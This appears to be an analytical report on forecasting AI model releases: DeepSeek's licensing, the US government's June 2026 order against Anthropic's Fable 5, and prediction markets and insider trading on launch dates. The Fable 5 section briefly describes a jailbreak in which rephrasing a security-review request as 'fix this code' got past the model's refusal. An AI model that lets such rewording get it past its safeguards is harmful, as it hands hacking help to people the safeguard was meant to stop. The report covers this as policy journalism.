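| October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Open weights, MIT licence |

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and made the company famous. R1's MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model with almost no conditions, whereas DeepSeek's earlier licence had banned certain uses. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that DeepSeek had used the MIT licence for every model since R1.

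Someone who read the 2024 interview would therefore have correctly predicted the form of nearly every later release. The interview was no use for predicting dates, and DeepSeek's own announcements were only a little better. In late June 2026 the company scheduled the official version of V4 for mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026), but V4-Flash came out on 31 July and V4-Pro on 13 August.

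Liang's position on money did not last as long. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that DeepSeek raised outside capital within two years of the interview, under pressure from rich competitors. He had described openness as a reason people worked at DeepSeek, whereas doing without investors depended on how much computing power the company needed. An analyst might have guessed from this that he would change his position on money first. He still kept control by putting in about 20 billion yuan himself, more than any other investor. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang also remained committed to building artificial general intelligence.

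### Profiling a leader who rarely speaks

Liang has given no press interviews since early 2025. A 2026 China Newsweek profile, *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价*, therefore relies on his past remarks and on Chi Yu, who was a research intern for a year from July 2023. Chi remembers Liang asking to be taught reinforcement learning, pressing people on technical details at weekly meetings and setting no performance targets. Chi's account is useful evidence of how Liang manages researchers, but he left before R1 and, as an intern, may have seen little of how Liang decides on releases.

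Leaked material can fill the gap if it is genuine. Yicai obtained a transcript of more than 34,000 Chinese characters and asked DeepSeek to confirm it, but DeepSeek had not answered by the time Yicai published. Three months before the leak, DeepSeek (2026) had asked readers of its V4 preview announcement to rely only on its official accounts. Several outlets reported the same main points, though they may all have used the same leaked text.

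Lin links the meeting to a second funding round that began in July, but OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates it to 20 May. The earlier date is supported by Jiang, who reported in June that Liang had spoken to investors about his vision the month before. If the meeting was in May, Liang was talking to people who were about to join the first round. Telling them that he would not maximise profit seems to go against his own interest, which would make the statement more credible, but he risked little because DeepSeek admitted investors by invitation and on restrictive terms.

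The transcript is probably long enough for Leadership Trait Analysis, but it comes from only one afternoon with one audience, and translation could change the word counts.

For most questions about releases, an analyst can study what DeepSeek does rather than Liang's personality. The company publishes a dated list of its releases, and each model's download page shows its licence. Analysts can also use other companies' filings, as Yicai did when it estimated DeepSeek's valuation at between 325 and 351 billion yuan from the disclosures of three listed companies that had invested in it indirectly.

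### The Chinese government's influence

Beijing has several ways to influence DeepSeek, but ownership is a weak one. The state's AI investment fund contributed about 980 million yuan, or 2% of the first funding round. Liang also does some of what officials want without being obviously ordered to. ChinaTalk's analysts report that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its AI chips, and that Liang told investors he was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. They think he accepts the role of national champion but would prefer some distance from the state.

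Three forecasts made before 2026 concerned the government and needed no profile of Liang:

- In December 2024, The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) suggested that Beijing's hands-off approach could soon change if a Chinese model took the lead.
- In March 2025, Yoon, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, thought Chinese companies might later restrict access to protect their revenue, and that Beijing might have its own reasons to rethink openness.
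- In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that the Communist Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong. They warned that a weak economy was now pulling the other way and made Beijing harder to predict.

None gave a date or a probability, but they were right about the general direction. In July 2026, The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a list that did not include DeepSeek.

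In October the Chinese government published draft export controls. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds, which include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Access through a website or API would stay exempt, so the rules would favour a closed release over open weights for a model above these thresholds.

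DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash-1017 within days of the draft. An account linked to state television then wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use", according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If that is accurate, officials already have a formal role in some of DeepSeek's release decisions. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models but is not doing so.

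Other companies became more cautious that autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to support cyberattacks. The draft rules probably contributed, but Alibaba may also have had the commercial motives that Yoon described. There seems to be no published evidence that officials ordered DeepSeek to release or withhold a particular model's weights.

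### Principles or business reasons

Zuckerberg's principles could not have predicted Meta's changes of course, because he held them throughout. The business conditions in his 2024 letter were better predictors. Meta kept its best models closed as it moved towards selling access, and when it opened one again, the licence protected those sales. But the conditions didn't predict when Meta would return to open weights, since it was still selling access in August 2026. The sceptics' theory that latecomers give models away was also wrong in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though an executive admitted it trailed rivals in some areas (Quartz, 2026).

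Heeding the July 2025 caution could have improved forecasts of Meta's releases. Meta launched five main language models between September 2024 and the middle of 2026, three with open weights and two without. A reader of the 2024 letter who gave each a 90% chance of being open would have had an average Brier score of (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 5 = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. A reader who lowered the forecast to 50% after the caution would have scored (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.11. The choice of 50% benefits from hindsight, but even a smaller cut would have helped.

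A constant 90% forecast of open weights would have scored 0.01 on every DeepSeek model in the table since R1. Liang's principles and his business reasons both favored open weights, so this record can't show which mattered. The record is also weak evidence for profiling, because most Chinese labs were releasing open weights and a forecaster who had never heard of Liang could have used that base rate.

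DeepSeek's next large model will be a harder test. In September DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro on its own service and would send requests for it to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro launched. By mid-November V4.1-Pro had not appeared in its list of releases. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a successor only a quarter larger would reach the draft's threshold. Liang's statements suggest that DeepSeek will publish the weights, but Alibaba's decision and the draft rules suggest that it might not. If DeepSeek withholds them, the reason may be a government decision rather than a change in Liang's views.

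## The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government overrode Anthropic's decision to release Claude Fable 5 three days after the launch. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

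*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. A forecaster who had profiled only Anthropic's leaders would not have predicted it.

### The order and Anthropic's objection

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report, and Mowshowitz quotes her account in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave several models code that contained known or deliberately planted security flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they told it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

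Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy raised the matter with officials, and by Friday afternoon the government wanted the models offline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick demanded a licence for any export of the two models and any transfer to a foreign national, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

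Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply immediately only by shutting down the models.

Officials gave their reasons mostly in anonymous remarks. They maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source familiar with the government's thinking, who said that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) cites a senior official who thought the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

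In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

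The evidence about the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. The company later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted, though she had received the report from Anthropic. But officials may have worried less about this jailbreak than about the capabilities the next one would unlock.

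### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

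Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, treats such promises as conditions of the model's return. Anthropic described them as partly continuing work it was already doing.

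### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, and his department administers export controls. But he called Amodei that day "at the direction of President Trump", according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because hackers might use such a model against banks. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent received Jassy's warning and told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also spoke with Amodei and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not usually handle AI policy but was involved by Friday morning. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names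 four more officials who joined parts of the discussions.

By Hermann and Hermann's test, the decision unit that imposed the order was probably Trump as a predominant leader, with Lutnick carrying it out. The decision to lift it looked more like a coalition's. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and several agency heads then approved the later ones in turn. On 19 June Trump said in an interview that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the order stayed in force for another 11 days. He could presumably have ended it sooner, so the agencies could keep it in place only because he let them.

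### Where the accounts conflict

Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday, during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials sent him to Bessent. Politico reported that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Politico's story circulated under two titles, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* and *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), so the two are a single account. Mowshowitz quotes the Financial Times as reporting that Jassy spoke on Friday and raised only broader concerns about frontier models. Amazon said that it does not share details of such discussions.

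Accounts of Friday's talks also differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

Anthropic said it had the government's explicit approval to launch Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that the government knew about the launch and did not object. A forecaster who mistook this lack of objection for approval would have underestimated the risk of government action against Fable 5.

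The motive is also in dispute. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person who said officials partly suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Mowshowitz, relying on The Verge, thinks this story confuses the order with an incident some weeks earlier. Still, the laws Lutnick cited concern technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

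Some of the most quoted evidence came from very few sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Many commentators repeated this report without adding evidence for it. Axios later corroborated it with the same account of the call, apparently from a US official.

A claim about Mythos's power is much less well supported. The NSA's director reportedly told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified test systems within hours. An editor at The Economist relayed this and warned readers not to take it literally.

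### What a forecaster could have known before 12 June

The clearest warning came in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which the government had never done to an American company. That kept Anthropic's models out of military work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order.

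Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced the designation "in conjunction with the President's directive", according to his original post, quoted in *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting. Trump therefore did not merely follow a subordinate, although the news service of Kalshi, a prediction market, reported that he acted after the Pentagon. This makes the episode more useful for a profile of Trump.

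Other evidence suggested that the government would leave new models alone. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) described their April meeting as a possible easing of the conflict. Trump then delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The version he issued on 2 June explicitly barred mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026), but ten days later Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence.

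The Washington Post later reported better evidence, which Herrera and Nolan summarise. Before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

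Outsiders knew little of this before the order. No government had recalled a model before, so a careful forecaster might have put the chance of Fable 5 going offline within a week at a few per cent. The February episode justified a higher figure for Anthropic than for its rivals, because Trump had already used an unprecedented measure against the company, but a figure near 50% would have been hard to defend.

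Profiles of the individual officials could even have made the forecast worse. Bessent and Wiles had helped repair relations with Anthropic, so an analyst would probably have expected them to restrain the government. But Bessent helped lead the response. One official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us" and that some colleagues now regretted having wanted to give the company a chance.

### Forecasts during the outage

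Once the models were offline, forecasters could address the narrower question of when Americans would get Fable 5 back. Traders could bet on this on Kalshi and on Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). A contract's price on these markets roughly equals the probability that traders give the event. Octagon's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026) and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* recorded later prices. FutureSearch, a company that forecasts with AI, published dates by which it thought a return was as likely as not. Its analysis is in *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026).

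| Date in June | Forecaster | Forecast for US customers |
|---|---|---|
| About 14 | Polymarket | 76% by 1 July |
| 17 | Kalshi | 57% before 1 July |
| 18 | FutureSearch | Median date 12 July |
| 20 | FutureSearch | Median date 7 July |
| 23 | Kalshi | 36% before 1 July, 55% before 10 July |
| 23 | FutureSearch | Median date 9 July |
| 24 | Polymarket | 65% by 1 July |

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so whether a forecast was right depended on the contract's wording. Polymarket's rules counted any public return up to 11:59 p.m. on the date named, which makes "by 1 July" a yes. Kalshi's "before 1 July" required a return by the end of June, which makes it a no.

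A report on 22 June put the chance of a return by early July at 39%. The figure may have come from Kalshi, where the price for "before 1 July" fell from 62% to 41% that day. As a forecast for Kalshi's contract, 39% has a Brier score of 0.15. For Polymarket's contract, it has a score of 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50%. Whether 39% was a good forecast depended on the contract's wording, so the number was incomplete without it.

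Polymarket's price for 1 July rose 37 percentage points in the day to 24 June. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) cited a source close to the talks who said the government could lift its limits within the coming week, which proved right. Anthropic's public optimism was less reliable. On 18 June, its head of international business said he was very confident the models would be back "in the coming days", but users waited almost two weeks.

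FutureSearch tried to work out why officials had acted and then forecast a date for each possible motive. By 23 June it had these estimates:

| Possible main reason for the order | Probability | Median return for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Political leverage over Anthropic | 52% | 9 July |
| Real worry about foreign access | 30% | 9 July |
| Sincere mistake about the jailbreak | 10% | 3 July |
| The model's abilities really were dangerous | 8% | 18 September |

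Three of the four motives, which together had 92% of the probability, led to dates within six days of one another, so knowing exactly what the officials wanted would probably have changed the forecast date very little. On 20 June, FutureSearch also made a direct forecast that did not split the question by motive. Its median was 2 July, one day from the actual date, while the longer analysis gave 7 July on the same day. This is only one case, so it can't show that the direct method is better.

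FutureSearch later graded its own analysis and counted three of its four main forecasts as successes. It had correctly expected a negotiated compromise and continued restrictions on Mythos. It also rated its timing forecast as close, though on 23 June it expected a wait of 16 days and the wait was 8. It was clearly wrong about foreign access, which it thought would probably not return in 2026 but which returned on the same day as American access. The order had targeted foreigners, so this forecast depended most directly on reading the officials' intentions.

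Another post, *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (2026), reaches similar conclusions, but it isn't independent support. Its author helps build FutureSearch's forecasting system, and the post describes an earlier stage of the same project, when political leverage still had a probability below 50%.

The main argument for political leverage was that the government had singled out Anthropic. That argument weakened within weeks, when OpenAI held back the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. An official had told Axios on 13 June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. That remark was more useful for forecasting OpenAI's launch than any theory about hostility to Anthropic. Hostility may still partly explain why Anthropic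 received a legal order after its launch, while OpenAI received a request before its own.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had often criticised Anthropic, denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. He said the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate.

### Why officials are harder to profile than founders

Zuckerberg and Liang each control a company, have made many similar release decisions and have published their reasons. A forecaster of the June order, by contrast, would have needed to follow the president, at least three other senior figures, two technical agencies and the relations among them. Some of those relations were poor. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) cites sources who said that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough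 urgency. A White House spokesperson replied that the two men were working closely together.

The group was also changing, so even an accurate profile of the people who shaped AI policy in January would have covered the wrong people by June. Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI earlier in the year. Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's AI policy, was about to leave, and a senior adviser to Cairncross also planned to go. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, but the order made him central.

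Past decisions were little help in forecasting the order, and an analyst who listed only the government's established powers over AI releases would have left out the one it used. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that the public uses online.

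By Greenstein's standard, the lack of precedent should make profiles especially valuable, but it also leaves an analyst with little past behavior to build them from. Even perfect profiles of Trump, Lutnick and Bessent could not have predicted the order's immediate trigger, a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found that week.

### Trump and the September call for a slowdown

A second test came in September 2026, when Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. His comment about the lead over China, made when he delayed the executive order that spring, was a better guide to this response than the June order, since a general slowdown would threaten that lead. Someone who had concluded from the June order that Trump now favoured restraint would have expected him to be more receptive.

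The two decisions are compatible if Trump wants American AI to advance quickly but will act against a particular model when his officials call it a security threat. His profile could reasonably include this, though it is partly inferred from the decisions it explains. The September decision was also much easier to forecast, because Trump had to respond to a public proposal that conflicted with his stated policy. A forecaster could have predicted his answer from that policy alone, whereas relying on his stated policy in June would have led to the wrong forecast.

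## Betting markets on release dates: leaders' promises and inside information

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two markets that took bets on Fable 5's return, also sell contracts on when companies will launch new models. Anyone can look up the prices, so a forecaster has little reason to compile a profile of a chief executive unless it improves on them.

### How a release-date contract works

A typical example is a Polymarket contract on whether Grok 5 would come out by 30 June 2026. Grok is the model series of xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. On 3 June, a "Yes" share cost 6 cents, according to ClearMarket's *Grok 5 released by December 31?*, a page that collects prices. The share would pay $1 if the model came out in time and nothing if it didn't.

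Someone who thought the chance was 10% would expect to get back 10 cents on average for every 6 cents spent, so they would buy "Yes" shares and push the price up. Someone who thought the chance was 3% would buy "No" shares at about 94 cents, which pushes the "Yes" price down. The price settles where neither side wants to spend more, so people read 6 cents as a probability of about 6%. Grok 5 did not come out in June, so the 6% forecast had a Brier score of 0.06² = 0.0036, which is close to perfect, though the deadline was only four weeks away.

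Reading a price this way is only approximate. At about the same time, ClearMarket showed Kalshi's price for practically the same event at 14%. A trader could have bought "Yes" on Polymarket for 6 cents and "No" on Kalshi for about 86 cents, then collected $1 whatever happened, for a profit of about 8 cents before fees. Traders in a busy market would soon have closed that gap, but only $281 changed hands on the Polymarket contract in a day.

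A bet's outcome also depends on how the market defines a release. Polymarket's rules for Grok 5 accept an open beta or a waiting list that anyone can join, but not a private test. They also exclude any model called Grok 4.5. Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, so a trader who had bet on a later deadline because they expected a big new Grok would have won nothing, even though they were right that one was coming.

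### Promised dates and actual dates

Chief executives often announce when a model is coming. The table compares dates that Altman and Musk gave, mostly in posts on X, with what happened. Some promises were vague, so the length of a delay depends on how one reads them. The table counts Altman's "a few months" as three, which makes GPT-5 34 days late. Counting it as four would make GPT-5 3 days late.

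| Leader and model | What he said | Date used for the count | Release | Slip in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, GPT-5 | April 2025: in a few months | 4 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 34 |
| Altman, open-weight model | 10 June 2025: later this summer, but not June | 22 September 2025 | 5 August 2025 | None |
| Altman, open-weight model | 11 July 2025: the plan had been next week | 18 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 18 |
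| Musk, Grok 2 | July 2024: August | 31 August 2024 | 13 August 2024 | None |
| Musk, Grok 3 | July 2024: end of the year | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 |
| Musk, Grok 3.5 | April 2025: next week, for subscribers | 9 May 2025 | Never | No end date |
| Musk, Grok 4 | June 2025: just after 4 July | 4 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | 5 |
| Musk, Grok 5 | August 2025: before the end of the year | 31 December 2025 | Not out by 10 November 2026 | At least 314 |
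| Musk, Grok 4.7 | September 2026: in ten days | 12 September 2026 | By 21 September 2026 | At most 9 |

Sam Altman kept his promise of a summer release but missed the one-week window. He disclosed that window only when he announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests.

Musk's near-term release dates were mostly close. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported his promise to launch in ten days, and CoinGape's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Releases Grok 4.7 Ahead of New OpenAI, Anthropic Models* reported the launch little more than a week after the date he had given. Grok 3.5 is the exception. He promised it within days, but xAI skipped to Grok 4.

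Grok 5's release date has slipped repeatedly. Musk moved it from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that resells access to models, reports that in August 2026 he told investors the model would come out before the end of that year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that by 10 November he was predicting Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months".

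### Correcting the next promise

An analyst can turn this record into a correction. Slips in days are hard to compare, because nine days is a lot for a ten-day promise and very little for a six-month one. It works better to divide the time a model actually took by the time its maker promised, both counted from the day of the promise. For Musk's models this gives:

- Grok 2: 43 days ÷ 61 days = 0.7
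- Grok 3: 231 ÷ 183 = 1.3
- Grok 4: 12 ÷ 7 = 1.7
- Grok 4.7: at most 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9
- Grok 5: at least 3 so far
- Grok 3.5: no limit, since it never came out

The median of the six values lies between 1.7 and 1.9, so the analyst multiplies the time Musk next promises by about 1.8. Three months from 10 November 2026 is 92 days, or 166 days when multiplied by 1.8. That puts the median date for Grok 5 in late April 2027 instead of early February.

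The analyst can also use the record to estimate the probability that Musk will meet the date. He met one of the six dates in the record. With so few cases, statisticians often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to avoid extreme estimates, which gives (1 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 25%. The analyst might go lower for Grok 5, because Musk has already missed at least two dates for that model.

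A fairer test applies the method to a promise whose result it didn't use. In August 2025, when Musk first promised Grok 5 by the end of the year, the record held only Grok 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. The middle value was then 1.5, which pointed to about March 2026. That was closer than Musk's date but still at least eight months too early. The probability estimate was more useful. One promise kept out of four gives (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 33% for a launch by 31 December 2025, and a Brier score of 0.11. Someone who trusted Musk enough to say 90% would have scored 0.81.

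This correction is probably the simplest useful thing a profile can contain, but it may not need to be specific to Musk. *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) described Grok 3 as one of a growing number of flagship models that had missed their launch windows. Altman's two narrower dates slipped too. A correction for AI executives in general might have worked about as well, but six promises from Musk and three from Altman are too few to tell. The list is also biased, because journalists write more about missed dates than about kept ones.

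### Evidence of insider trading

Some traders seem to have much better information than a chief executive's posts provide. In the week before OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. The Information reported that four of them together made more than $13,000. The betting looks suspicious, but an attentive outsider could have made the same bet because press reports had already suggested that a launch was close.

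A month earlier, an account called AlphaRaccoon won a larger sum, over $150,000, by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. In December, the account won more than $1 million betting on which names would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches.

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he ran the account and used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million. The announcement does not mention Gemini, and reports of the complaint describe bets on search rankings. The charges make inside knowledge of the Gemini launch more plausible but do not prove it.

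The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling not covered by American commodities law, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes a Wired report that he was not outright denying that he profited from internal information.

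The broadest evidence comes from Unusual Whales, a financial data analysis company. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that it flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts, or wallets, as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. These included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Polymarket records trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can follow each wallet without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other things.

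The most striking cluster of bets came before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. Luck is a poor explanation for this pattern. But one person can open 13 wallets, so the number of people who knew may have been small, and bets by staff would look the same as bets by outsiders who had received a leak.

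Other flagged trades are weaker evidence. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again. By then, newspapers were reporting talks about his return. A search for new accounts with big wins will also find some traders who were just lucky, and Unusual Whales' count doesn't show how many similar accounts lost. Dubach reports that about 85% of the trades flagged by another tool, Polysights, won. That figure means little without the prices, because shares bought at 85 cents should win about 85% of the time.

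Only one case involving an AI company's staff rests on more than inference or an untested charge. By February 2026 OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, according to its applications chief, Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the dismissal does not confirm that they involved a release date. No public evidence connects the employee to the 60 wallets.

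### Knowing a plan without knowing the person

None of these traders needed insight into Altman or Google's chief executive. Google said the accused engineer reached the search data with a tool available to all employees, according to *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*, an Associated Press story published by WCBI. A junior employee who sees a launch date on an internal page can forecast better that week than a biographer who has studied the chief executive for years.

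People who know a company's plans can still lose bets on its release dates. An OpenAI employee who bet on 10 July 2025 that the open-weight model would come out the following week, as planned, would have lost. Musk presumably knows more about xAI's plans than anyone, but his dates for Grok 5 have been wrong by months. Inside information is most valuable in the last hours before a release, when little can go wrong. Earlier than that, even an insider has to estimate how often plans slip.

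### Rules against insider trading

Polymarket at first welcomed informed traders. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (Gizmodo, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). In late March 2026 Polymarket published rules that ban trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and ban betting by people who can influence the result. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) also reports that the American regulator's new head of enforcement promised to pursue such cases. By then Kalshi, which already banned insider trading, had fined a user who traded on information from an employer.

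Employers have moved more slowly. OpenAI updated its policy to explicitly ban staff from using confidential information on prediction markets. But when Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds, few had explicit rules, and Google had no comment (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* found that only a few S&P 500 companies had updated their policies. General rules against using company secrets for personal gain may cover such bets anyway.

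The law is unsettled. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge let the first American prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market go ahead, against a soldier accused of betting on a military operation he knew about. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge left for trial whether such contracts fall under commodities law. The Google engineer's defence depends partly on the same question.

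If the rules against insider trading work, prices just before a launch will contain less inside information, so public evidence about the people in charge will be more useful to forecasters.

### Where a profile could still beat the price

Close to a launch, a profile can improve the forecast only a little. Suppose traders with inside information have pushed a contract to 90%, and the chief executive then gives the kind of interview that doubles the odds of a release. Odds of 9 to 1 become 18 to 1, which raises the probability only to 95%. The same interview would raise a forecast that started from a 40% base rate to about 57%.

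Forecasters can adjust a base rate for what a leader said in this week's interview, because the base rate doesn't include that evidence. If traders also saw the interview, the market price may already reflect it, in which case even a small adjustment to the price counts the same evidence twice. A profile can improve on the price only if it contains something traders have missed or misjudged.

That is more likely weeks or months before a release, when few insiders know a date and any date they know may change. No published study seems to have measured how accurate release-date markets are that far ahead. The nearest evidence concerns interest rates. Dubach summarises a 2026 paper by the economists Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright, who found that Kalshi's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's rate 150 days ahead had about the same average error as a survey of professional forecasters.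 The market's median forecast on the day before each meeting since 2022 matched the decision.

AI releases are probably harder to forecast than interest-rate decisions. The Federal Reserve publishes the dates of its meetings and its officials hint at what they will do, so traders only have to guess the rate. An AI company chooses its release date and can change it without telling anyone. Traders also put far more money into interest-rate contracts than the few hundred dollars a day that traded on Grok 5.

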